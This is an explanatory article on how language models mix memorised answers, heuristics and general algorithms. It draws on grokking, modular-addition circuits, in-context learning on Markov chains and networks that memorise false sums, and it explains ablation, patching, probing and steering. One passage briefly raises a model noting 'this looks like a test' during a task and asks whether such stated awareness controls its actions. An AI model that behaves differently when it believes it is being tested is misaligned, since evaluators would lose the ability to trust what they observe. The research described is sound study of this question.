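# How memorised answers, heuristics and algorithms coexist in AI models, and what this means for predicting what a model will do

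## What are memorised answers, heuristics and algorithms, and how can one network use all three?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a passage of text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Given "24 + 38 =", a good model continues with "62". The network could have reached this answer in at least three ways, and the output alone does not show how it did.

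1. It could have stored the sum. If "24 + 38 = 62" turned up often enough in the training text, the network may simply reproduce the ending whenever it meets the beginning.
2. It could have used rules of thumb. Even plus even ends in an even digit, and a number in the twenties plus a number in the thirties lies between 50 and 68. Neither rule gives the answer, though together they cut the candidates to ten.
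3. It could have worked the sum out. Four plus eight is twelve, write 2 and carry 1, then two plus three plus the carried 1 is six.

The difference hardly matters on this problem, but it does for 2,417 + 3,885, which probably appears nowhere in the training text. The stored sum doesn't help, the even-plus-even rule doesn't apply because both numbers are odd, and only the carrying procedure still gives 6,302.

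A *memorised answer* is a response the network has stored for a particular input or near copies of it, and it does not extend to new cases. A *heuristic* is a simple rule that gives the right answer over part of the input range and a wrong answer or none elsewhere. An *algorithm* is a procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a given kind, including inputs that were not in the network's training data. A *mechanism* is any part of the computation that pushes the output towards some answer, so the term covers all three.

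For some tasks, a network has little alternative to memorisation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of networks, gives the example that knowing LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help in working out Donovan Mitchell's team. English plurals are a mixed case, because adding "s" works most of the time but "children" has to be memorised. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) draws the distinctions differently. It defines memorisation as near-exact recall that typically survives only small changes of wording, which suggests rephrasing the question as a practical test. It reserves "reasoning" for a search whose number of steps depends on the problem, so a network could add perfectly and still not reason by this definition.

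The boundaries between the three kinds are also blurred. Suppose a network stores the sum of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. That takes 10,000 entries, and within that range, comparing inputs and outputs could not distinguish the table from an algorithm. If the network ignores the order of the two numbers, it needs only 5,050 entries, but it is then using a rule (a + b = b + a) as well as a table. The addition algorithm taught in schools also includes a table, the hundred single-digit sums that children memorise, and uses carrying to apply it to numbers of any length.

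Google DeepMind's team points out that, over any finite set of inputs, you can describe each unit of a network exactly by listing its response to every input, and the output is then a sum of these lists. This is true whether the network has found a general rule or memorised everything. The difference is whether a shorter, more useful description also exists, such as "this unit responds to vertical edges".

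### How training and the residual stream make room for all three

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which in a large model are billions of adjustable numbers. Training starts with random weights. A program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). The program then computes a penalty called the *loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11. The program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and nudges the weight that way. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

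The loss depends only on the answer. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) stress in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that we can infer little from the training objective about how a model meets it. A stored sum or a carrying procedure lowers the loss if it makes "62" more probable, so training can strengthen both.

Whether both can then operate together depends on the network's design. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of how a transformer's parts fit together. For each token in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The list starts as a representation of the token. Each layer then computes something from the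 list and adds the result back in.

Two kinds of component do this. *Attention heads* move information between positions, so a head at the "=" sign can fetch information from the position of "24". Each layer has many heads, which run in parallel. *MLPs* (multilayer perceptrons) work on one position at a time. An MLP consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has entries. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream and adds its own fixed list of numbers to the stream, scaled by the strength of the response.

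After the last layer, the model compares the finished list with a fixed direction for each token in its vocabulary. The result is that token's *logit*, the score it receives before a final step turns all the scores into probabilities. Because the finished list is a sum, so is the logit:

$$\text{logit}(t) = u_t \cdot x_0 + \sum_c u_t \cdot o_c$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting list, $o_c$ is whatever component $c$ added to it, and $u_t$ is the direction for token $t$. Each component's direct effect on the score of "62" is a separate term, positive if it favours "62" and negative if it counts against it. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step just before the end, which multiplies all the terms by a common factor. That factor depends on everything in the stream, so the terms are not quite as separate as they look.)

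Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the equations of a very small transformer, with one layer of attention heads and no MLPs, and showed that the whole model is a sum of paths from input to output. One path skips the heads and amounts to a table of which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other paths runs through one head, which uses an earlier token to adjust the prediction. Larger models can't be split up this simply, because their MLPs are not linear and later layers build on the output of earlier ones, but the direct path from "Barack" to "Obama" is still one term in the sum.

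In this design, contributions stay in the stream unless a later component cancels them, so partial, redundant and conflicting signals can coexist without a central coordinator, as Queloz and Beckmann (2026) point out in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. For example, nothing compares a recalled sum with a computed one and discards one of them. Google DeepMind's team found a mild case of such coexisting signals in Pythia 2.8B, a mid-sized open model. When the model looked up which sport an athlete plays, the information that the athlete's first name was George remained in the stream up to the output, though it was of little use for the question.

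A transformer can still be selective. A neuron can stay inactive on most inputs, and a head can ignore most of the text. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some neurons and heads erase earlier contributions by writing their negatives. But the network has to learn to be selective in these ways, and it may do so for some inputs and not others. We therefore need to ask separately whether an input activates a mechanism (*recruitment*) and whether that mechanism's contribution settles the output (*control*). For example, a sound procedure for addition can be active and still be outweighed by a larger contribution from elsewhere in the network.

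### Circuits, and four tools for finding them

A *circuit* is a set of network components that together carry out one identifiable computation. The components usually lie in several layers, and any of them may belong to other circuits. A much-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", using attention heads that copy the right name into the prediction. Queloz and Beckmann use the word only for components that implement a procedure, not for those that recall a fact. The broader sense is more convenient when asking whether a network is recalling a fact or implementing a procedure.

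Researchers can find the components that produce an answer without understanding how they work. Google DeepMind's team narrowed the lookup of 1,500 athletes' sports to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, but could not explain how those layers do it and came to think that no such explanation may exist. An algorithm has meaningful intermediate results, such as the carried 1 in addition, but pure recall needs none, so there may be nothing to find inside the layers except a table of athletes and their sports.

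Four tools do most of the work in this field, and they license quite different conclusions.

*Ablation* means switching a component off, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measuring how much worse the model's output gets. If the output gets worse, that is evidence that the intact model relied on the component for that input. An unchanged output is much weaker evidence that the model didn't rely on it, because other components can compensate. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much of this apparent compensation comes from components that already oppose the ablated one in the intact model. When that component is removed, their opposition shrinks too, so the damage looks smaller than the component's real contribution.

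*Activation patching* copies internal values from one run of the model into another to find which of them change the output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used it to study why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire. The study ran each prompt with and without the prohibition, recorded the internal values, and then repeated the prohibited run with one layer's values replaced by those from the unprohibited run. If the forbidden word becomes more likely, the values copied into that layer promote it. Patching results can vary a good deal with the choice of prompts and the quantity measured, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) goes too far in crediting the method with "definitive causal claims". *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats the methodologists' advice to read the results as evidence that a component contributes under one particular setup. They do not describe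 the model's whole algorithm.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a piece of information, such as whether a sum is even, from a model's internal values. A probe that works on fresh examples shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) encountered this limit with models that track a changing state and write it down after every move. A probe for the current state succeeded in every version of the model they trained, because the state was already written in the text. The probe's success therefore could not distinguish the versions that computed from the state from any that did not.

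*Steering* means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal values and observing how its behaviour changes. In the best-known case, Anthropic's researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the direction can drive behaviour, but not whether the unsteered model produces the same behaviour in the same way. Shih and colleagues steered a Llama model into translating English to Spanish and a Qwen model into changing verbs from present to past. The added change had to be 26 times as large as the change that naturally occurs at that point in Llama, and 77 times as large in Qwen. A change of natural size did very little.

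The same researchers also provide stronger evidence by editing the state-tracking model's internal record of the current state while leaving the visible text unchanged. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, while comparable edits in unrelated directions had the intended effect in about 2%. This shows that the model's later computation used the edited record.

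### Is a network anything more than a bag of heuristics?

Researchers disagree about what these tools will find. Some expect almost only heuristics. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues that language models more likely learn "bags of heuristics" for predicting tokens than a model of the world, and that this leaves them with a superficial grasp of reality. In the strong version of this hypothesis, a network consists entirely of heuristics. Each layer contains many simple local rules, which work on the results of the previous layer's rules. This would explain why models are excellent at one task and poor at a similar one, and why several components often do nearly the same job. It also fits the simple rules that interpretability researchers keep finding, though such rules are the easiest thing to find.

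The obvious objection is that this view fits everything, because any computation breaks down into simple steps if one allows enough of them. A computer is made of logic gates that are each trivial to understand, but a list of the gates would explain very little about what the computer is doing. Defenders reply that their real prediction is that people should be able to understand the pieces one by one and learn something about the model by doing so. That prediction is testable, at least once somebody defines what counts as a piece.

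Much of the disagreement is about that last point. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. The model did unusually well at a shift of 13, by far the most common on the internet, which suggests memorisation. It also did better at small shifts than at large ones, as expected if it moves one letter at a time and sometimes makes a mistake. Critics of the strong hypothesis took the second result as a sign of a general method. A defender can answer that much the same computation is just a chain of heuristics, such as "b follows a" and "c follows b", which the model can follow up to a point.

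If any simple step counts as a heuristic, then carrying the 1 is a heuristic too, and the hypothesis that models use only heuristics rules out almost nothing. If a heuristic is a rule that fails outside some range, then one general algorithm in one network is enough to refute the hypothesis, and researchers have found one in small networks trained on clock-style arithmetic. There is still good evidence, including from arithmetic, for the weaker claim that heuristics account for much of what large language models do. Studies of these heuristics can make different kinds of claim, however. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines its heuristics from the structure of the task and tests which candidate rule best matches the model. The arithmetic research from which it borrows the phrase "bag of heuristics" started from individual neurons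 and worked out what each one does.

The other camp replies that models also contain clean algorithms and accurate representations, and that a bad answer is poor evidence against them. One test case is a small transformer that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on Manhattan taxi routes. Its turns were nearly always legal, but the street map its answers implied contained impossible streets, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers kept forcing detours. They concluded that it had come nowhere near recovering the real map. Queloz and Beckmann report that they and André Freitas later looked inside the same model and recovered a faithful map of Manhattan. The errors arose in a later step, which locates the taxi on the map and became unreliable on unfamiliar trips. So the model behaved like a bag of heuristics because it sometimes failed to apply the accurate map it had.

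In 2024 Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, described language models in a way that leaves room for both camps, as "collections of competing mechanisms". In his account, a model's output combines the votes of a circuit that retrieves knowledge, one that copies from the text, and an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences. He also saw an advantage in this arrangement, since quick heuristics let a model do more in one pass through its layers. This picture fits the additive design best. It replaces the question of what kind of thing a language model is with the question of which of its mechanisms will prevail on a given input.

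That question is harder when the output is a statement about the model itself or its task. Queloz and Beckmann discuss a case in which GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then paired "out" with "soft" when completing a poem in that scheme. When asked, it correctly answered that the two words do not rhyme. Whatever produced the explanation did not control the writing of the poem. Suppose a model writes "this looks like a test" partway through a task. Some set of mechanisms produced that sentence, which is an example of *stated awareness*. Other mechanisms may produce the model's next action, although the sentence is now part of the input to all of them. When does a model's statement about its situation control what it does next?

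## How does a network come to hold a memorised solution and a general one at the same time?

Most of what researchers know about this comes from small networks that learn arithmetic, where every possible question fits in one table. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained transformers with about 400,000 weights to fill in such tables. One table covered division *modulo* 97, where the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock. Every number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the network on half the table and tested it on the other half.

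Within 1,000 training steps, the network answered almost all the training questions correctly, but it did no better than chance on the other half of the table, which it had not seen. Its accuracy on these unseen questions began to climb at around step 100,000 and was nearly perfect by about step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this late improvement *grokking*.

The network took longer to generalise when it saw less of the table. For one task, combining rearrangements of five objects, removing one percentage point of training data increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50% when the network was training on about 25 to 30% of the table. On some tables, the network did not generalise before training ended. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it had only memorised its examples by then, even when it had seen 95% of the table.

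The accuracy curve gives the false impression that the network memorises, gets stuck and then finds the rule all at once.

### Adding numbers on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113, where 100 + 20 = 7. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Its accuracy on the rest jumped after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

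Modular addition works like turning the hand of a clock with 113 hours. To add $b$ to $a$, you start with the hand at $a$ and turn it $b$ hours further, starting again from 0 if it passes the top. The network uses several such clocks at once, which differ in how far the hand moves when you add 1. On clock $k$, it moves $k/113$ of a full turn, so the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The computation has four steps.

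1. The network converts $a$ and $b$ into the coordinates of their points on each circle, which are $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply and combine these to get the coordinates of the sum. With $A$ for the angle of the first number and $B$ for the angle of the second, the school formulas for adding angles give:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

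$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A \cos B + \cos A \sin B$$

3. For each candidate answer $c$, the output weights turn the hand back by $c$, which gives $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. This equals 1 if $c$ is the right answer and is smaller otherwise.
4. The logit of $c$ is the sum of these values over all the clocks.

One clock would not be enough, because the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours on the clock. On clock 14, numbers that differ by 8 are next to each other (8 × 14 = 112, one short of a full turn), so an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right one scores 1. The network used five clocks, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On clock 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five clocks count equally, the wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total and the right answer scores 5.

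The researchers checked this account by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss, which was already tiny, by 70%. So the finished network relied on the circular addition, and whatever else it still contained made its predictions slightly worse.

### Eight thousand epochs with both solutions

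Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back through training and measure the two solutions separately. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the logits, so it measures how well the circular addition would do alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training questions when only those five frequencies are removed. Memorised answers have no regular pattern and their contribution is spread over all the frequencies, so removing five hardly affects them. If excluded loss is high, the network must be getting its training answers from the circular addition.

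| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | still high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the training and test curves stayed flat for 8,000 epochs, while the network's answers to the training questions came less and less from memory and more and more from the circular addition. For much of the time between memorising and generalising, the network held both solutions. Beckmann and Queloz call grokking a transition from rote memorisation to principled understanding, which describes the start and end well.

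The network still failed on unseen questions because its logits are the sum of both solutions' contributions. On a training question, both raise the score of the right answer. On an unseen question, the memorised solution has no correct answer stored but still adds something to the scores. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes this as "noise" that heavily hampers the general algorithm. Accuracy on unseen questions jumps in the cleanup phase, when the memorised contributions shrink. The general mechanism is therefore active on unseen questions well before it determines the answers to them.

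These measures can be computed only after training, because they rely on the five frequencies found in the finished network. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would happen.

### Why the memorised solution shrinks

A network that already answers every training question correctly seems to have no reason to change. The usual explanation involves *weight decay*, a common addition to the loss that penalises large weights:

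$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ is all the network's weights and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. Even when every answer is right, the first term can fall further if the network becomes more confident, which takes larger logits and usually larger weights. The second term pushes the weights down. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a circuit *efficient* if it produces large logits from small weights. When two circuits both answer the training questions correctly, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

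Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. Memorising each extra example takes more weight, whereas the circular addition needs the same amount for 2,000 examples as for 12,000. Memorising is more efficient for a handful of examples. There must be a larger *critical dataset size* at which the two circuits are equally efficient, and above which the general solution is more efficient.

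The general solution must also be slower to learn than the memorised one, or there would be no delay. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two ready-made solutions whose strengths training could adjust. Test performance jumped late when the general solution needed smaller weights for the same output but was slower to learn. When it needed larger weights, test loss never fell. When the two were equally fast, test loss fell together with training loss. No one has yet explained why the general circuit is slower in real networks.

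To test the efficiency claim, they trained networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce logits of the same size, while networks that used almost only the circular addition did not.

The researchers also predicted that a network could lose a rule it had already learned. They trained networks on the whole addition table until every answer was correct, then continued training on only a small part of it. The networks kept answering that part correctly, but if it was small enough, their accuracy on the rest of the table collapsed to nearly zero. The researchers named this *ungrokking*. The collapse began at a sharp threshold in the size of the smaller set, and this threshold hardly moved when they changed the strength of the weight decay, as the theory predicts. A network can therefore lose a general rule without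 seeing a counterexample, because memorising a small enough set takes smaller weights than computing the rule.

When the training set is near the critical size, the mixture of the two solutions can last. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six ended with middling test accuracy, including one at 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully. Six in 200 is few, given that the researchers chose the range where they expected such cases, but the six are direct evidence that training can leave a network with both solutions at comparable strength.

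A network's earlier training also affects which solution dominates. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples. Networks that had already learned the whole table fell to 70% only when the researchers cut their data to between 800 and 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an oversimplified concept. Knowing what data a network was last trained on is not enough to predict which solution dominates.

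### Does grokking always mean that a rule has replaced memory?

The theory does not explain why the network in Power and colleagues' million-step run grokked without weight decay. The evidence conflicts, because Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation is incomplete, and suspect that the training procedure itself has a bias similar to weight decay's.

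*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) explains grokking by the overall size of a network's weights. Training loss plotted against that size is L-shaped, because the network can fit the training data at any sufficiently large size, while test loss is U-shaped, because the network generalises only in a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights therefore fits its training data quickly but generalises only once its weights have shrunk into that range. Liu and colleagues used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. Varma and colleagues consider the result compatible with their own, since large starting weights are one way to make the general solution slow to develop.

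A late jump in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a rule has replaced memory, and two papers from 2026 describe jumps that don't fit that account. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a late, abrupt improvement in a linear network that could not memorise its training sample, and suggests that "grokking" may cover several different phenomena. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that had to combine stored facts, and found that models followed the same reasoning paths whether they had grokked or not. The late jump in those models came from connecting memorised facts to circuits that had already formed. The evidence that a rule replaces memory is strong in modular addition because researchers measured both solutions.

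Later evidence gives more support to the importance of data. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained 384 versions of a small network on modular arithmetic. Doubling the data made generalisation start about four times as early, while doubling the network's width made it start only about 1.2 times as early.

Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and learning speed to matter in language models too, but they don't expect one dramatic jump. Arithmetic tables have one solution that is learned quickly but is inefficient and another that is learned slowly but is efficient, with nothing in between. Language requires spelling, grammar, facts and much else, with circuits of every speed and efficiency. It also contains exceptions that no rule covers, such as the plural "children", and no general circuit could replace memorisation for these.

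### One task, several algorithms

Even when a network has found a general solution, we can't assume we know which one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and found two main algorithms. They call the one described above the *Clock*. It has to multiply the coordinates of the two numbers, which attention makes possible. They found the other, the *Pizza*, in networks where they had kept the attention pattern constant.

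An ordinary clock face is enough to show how the Pizza works. Mark the two numbers and find the point halfway between them. For 1 + 3 this midpoint lies towards 2, and for 7 + 9 it lies towards 8, directly opposite. Both sums come to 4 on a twelve-hour clock, as does every sum whose midpoint falls on the line through 2 and 8, except at the centre. The network only has to find which line the midpoint is on, and for this it needs absolute values but no multiplication. The centre is the weak spot. The numbers 1 and 7 face each other, as do 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint there, although one sum is 8 and the other 10. The logit for answer $c$ reflects this:

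$$|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The second factor is the Clock's logit. The first shrinks to nothing as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle.

The Pizza network made up for this by running several copies. With one circle it answered 32.8% of questions correctly, and with three circles 91.4%. With three more circles, on which formerly opposite numbers lie close together, it answered every question in the table correctly. Each copy was unreliable, but the copies failed on different questions and their contributions added up. By the definitions used here, each copy is closer to a heuristic than to an algorithm.

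Small design changes could change which method a network learned. Networks whose attention had more freedom were more likely to learn the Clock, though wider networks needed more of that freedom before they switched to it. Some networks fell between the two methods. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these networks used some circles for one method and some for the other, but did not confirm this. Only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles.

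Some later work disputes that these are different algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) hypothesises that the networks all compute the same mapping, from pairs of points on two circles to one point on a third, and differ only in the intermediate steps. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also looks for a single abstract method behind the variants. Much of the disagreement is about how abstractly to describe the computation. The less abstract description matters for predicting errors, because an isolated Pizza circle fails on opposite numbers and an isolated Clock circle does not.

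In other cases a heuristic becomes part of the general procedure. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to work out the final order of three or five objects after up to 100 rearrangements, a task like following a ball under shuffled cups. Some models learned an *associative algorithm*, which merges neighbouring moves into pairs, then pairs into fours and fours into eights, so that seven rounds of merging are enough for 100 moves. None of the models tracked the order one move at a time.

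Other models learned a *parity-associative algorithm*, which starts with a shortcut. Any rearrangement can be made with either an odd or an even number of swaps, and a model can work out which by counting the odd moves. For five objects, this cuts the possible orders from 120 to 60. The model then finds the rest of the answer by merging. Like the even-plus-even rule for 24 + 38, the shortcut is always right but only narrows down the answer.

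Several kinds of evidence distinguish the two. In the parity models, a probe could read parity (odd or even) from early layers, and some attention heads attended mainly to the odd moves. The researchers found no such heads in the associative models, where a probe could read parity only at the last layer or not at all. Patching the middle layers of parity models caused errors specifically in parity. Li and colleagues caution that such signs are necessary for each algorithm but don't prove that a model follows it exactly.

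Both types of model eventually fail as sequences get longer, but the parity models generally fail sooner. Over some range of lengths, their heuristic still gives the correct parity even though they no longer get the order right.

Which algorithm a model learned could depend only on the order of its training examples. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms. Pythia models mostly learned the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on ordinary text, and the parity version if they had not. The pretrained models consistently switched to the parity version if they were first trained on parity alone. In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Li explains that models which use a heuristic early in training build it into their mechanisms, and tend to generalise worse as a result.

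### When memorising wins in the end

*In-context learning* is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without any change to its weights. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studied it in two-layer transformers that predict sequences made from ten possible symbols. Each sequence came from a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one, so a ten-by-ten table of probabilities describes it completely. The researchers chose a fixed set of chains before training and drew all the training sequences from them. A model trained this way can predict the next symbol in four ways.

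| | From counts of single symbols | From counts of neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Generalise** | Predict each symbol as often as it has appeared in this sequence | Predict what has usually followed the current symbol in this sequence |
| **Memorise** | Use the symbol counts to recognise the training chain, then apply its stored table | Use the pair counts to recognise the training chain, then apply its stored table |

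Here a model memorises the chains rather than particular sequences, so it can handle a new sequence from a familiar chain but fails on sequences from a new chain.

All the models began by generalising from single symbols. Those trained on fewer than about 94 chains then memorised, first using single symbols and later pairs. Those trained on more switched abruptly to generalising from pairs, but with fewer than an estimated 7,000 chains they eventually memorised too. Above that number, they should keep generalising. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, and a second method gave a figure nearer 5,000.

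The strategies rely on different circuits, which Gibson and colleagues traced by ablating one connection at a time. To generalise from pairs, the model uses its first attention layer to record, at each position, which symbol came just before. The second layer then finds the positions that follow earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads the symbols there. Researchers call this arrangement an *induction head*. To memorise from pairs, the model instead uses the second layer to average information about all the pairs in the sequence into a summary, the *task vector*, which identifies the chain. The last MLP uses the task vector and the current symbol to make the prediction. When the researchers patched the task vector from a sequence of chain B into a run on chain A, the model predicted according to chain B. This is good evidence that the vector controls which table the model applies.

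The two thresholds have different causes. Gibson and colleagues explain the lower one as a race, using a simple model in which the prediction is a mixture of two circuits' predictions:

$$\hat\pi \approx \vartheta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b$$

Training raises the share $\vartheta$ when circuit $a$ currently gives the correct symbol a higher probability than circuit $b$. The share also scales how strongly training adjusts each circuit, so the one that is ahead improves faster and the other hardly improves at all. A small early lead for one circuit can therefore stop the other from developing, even if the other would have been better in the end. In experiments on the full transformer, slowing down the induction head roughly doubled the lower threshold. Giving the last MLP the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorising, raised that threshold tenfold. With 94 chains, each of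 64 runs that differed only in their random starting points either formed the induction head early or never formed it. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies a similar idea to modular arithmetic and examines whether the speeds of memorising and generalising predict the model size at which grokking begins.

The upper threshold seems to be a storage limit. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns task vectors into predictions lowered the threshold by a factor of ten.

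Between the thresholds, a network learns the general solution first and the memorised one later, which is the reverse of grokking. In modular addition, both solutions answer every training question correctly, so which one the network ends up using can depend on how large the weights for each need to be. With Markov chains, memorising gives better predictions on the training data, because a model needs fewer symbols to recognise a familiar chain than to estimate all the probabilities afresh. Longer training therefore doesn't always move a network towards the general solution.

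A circuit's layout also doesn't always show which solution it implements. When Gibson and colleagues trained the stripped-down memorising circuit on enough different chains, with a task vector large enough to hold a whole table of probabilities, it generalised to new chains about as well as possible without an induction head.

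## Why do memorised exceptions survive after the rule has been learned?

A language model that has memorised the false equation 42 + 58 = 137 can still answer 87 + 19 correctly. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) investigates why memorising a false answer does so little harm to the model's other answers.

In modular addition, the general circuit could replace the memorised answers because both solutions were right on every training question. With an exception, the rule's answer doesn't match the training data. If a network gives the false answer, "137", a probability of 1%, its loss on that example is 4.6, and at 99% the loss is 0.01. Weight decay penalises the extra weights needed to store the exception, but training will keep them as long as they lower the loss by more than they add to the penalty.

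Du and colleagues trained small transformers on two tasks. One was four-digit addition, with 40,000 training sums, 5% of which had a random wrong answer. Every digit of the wrong answer differed from the true one, so adding correctly did not help the network produce it. The other task was answering questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training text included the facts that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen, so the right answer is Helen. The researchers also replaced a small share of these training answers with random names. By the end of training, the networks reproduced nearly all the false answers they had been trained on and answered nearly all unseen questions correctly.

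The networks learned the rule first and the exceptions later, the opposite order to grokking. By step 4,000, the addition network gave the true sum for almost all the corrupted questions, although its training data never contained those true answers. The false answers started to replace them only after step 5,000.

### What happens inside a network that has learned false sums

The finished network still computed many of the true sums. Du and colleagues applied the network's final readout to the residual stream after each layer, a method called the *logit lens*. One layer before the end, the top-scoring first digit belonged to the true sum on about 50% of the corrupted questions and to the false answer on about 10%. After the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the network produced the rest of the true sum almost perfectly.

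They then traced the circuits for corrupted and for unseen questions. The two overlapped heavily, and the circuit for unseen questions was often a subset of the circuit for corrupted ones. Overlap is weak evidence that one computation depends on the other, since both could use the same components without interacting. The mentor task allowed a better test. To answer an unseen question about Adam's mentor, the network must work out that the mentor is Drew, but a memorised answer could skip that step. The researchers removed the directions in the residual stream that a probe could use to identify the mentor. This substantially harmed the memorised answers, though less than it harmed the answers to unseen questions.

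So the memorised answers depended partly on the general computation. "Drew" may be one of several clues the network uses to recognise the question. Ablating attention heads in the mentor task gave a similar result. Switching off a head that fetched one part of the question badly damaged the answers to unseen questions but harmed the memorised answers less. Du and colleagues conclude that the network spreads each memory over several parts of the input and several intermediate results, rather than looking it up with a single key.

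Du and colleagues also traced the change to individual neurons in the addition network. One training example gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108, when the true sum is 7564. Before the network memorised this, one influential neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterwards it kept roughly the same pattern, but its response to this one question had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. They call such deviations *outlier heuristics*. When they patched in the MLP activations from before memorisation, the network lost much of its support for the false answers, while its answers to unseen questions got only slightly worse. Memorising the false sum does little damage because the adjustments that produce it barely change how the network responds to other inputs.

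The logit-lens result also held in a larger network that the researchers trained from scratch, using the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 500 million weights. They tested error rates only up to 10% and expect the general solution to collapse if enough of the answers are wrong.

### "Went", "kept" and the past-tense debate

Most English verbs, including newly invented ones, form the past tense with "-ed", but there are exceptions, such as "go", which becomes "went". In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a simple network to produce both kinds of past tense without giving it any explicit rules. Their work started a long debate about how people produce them.

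Steven Pinker and his colleagues argued that English past tenses come from two mechanisms, a memory that stores irregular forms and a rule that adds "-ed" when the memory supplies nothing. Others argued that a single network handles both regular and irregular verbs. McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002), point out that most irregular forms are partly regular. "Kept" ends in the same "t" sound as "helped", so a network can use the same connections for both endings and only has to adjust the vowel. By their count, 177 of 181 irregular verbs share something with the regular pattern, all except "be", "go", "forgo" and "undergo".

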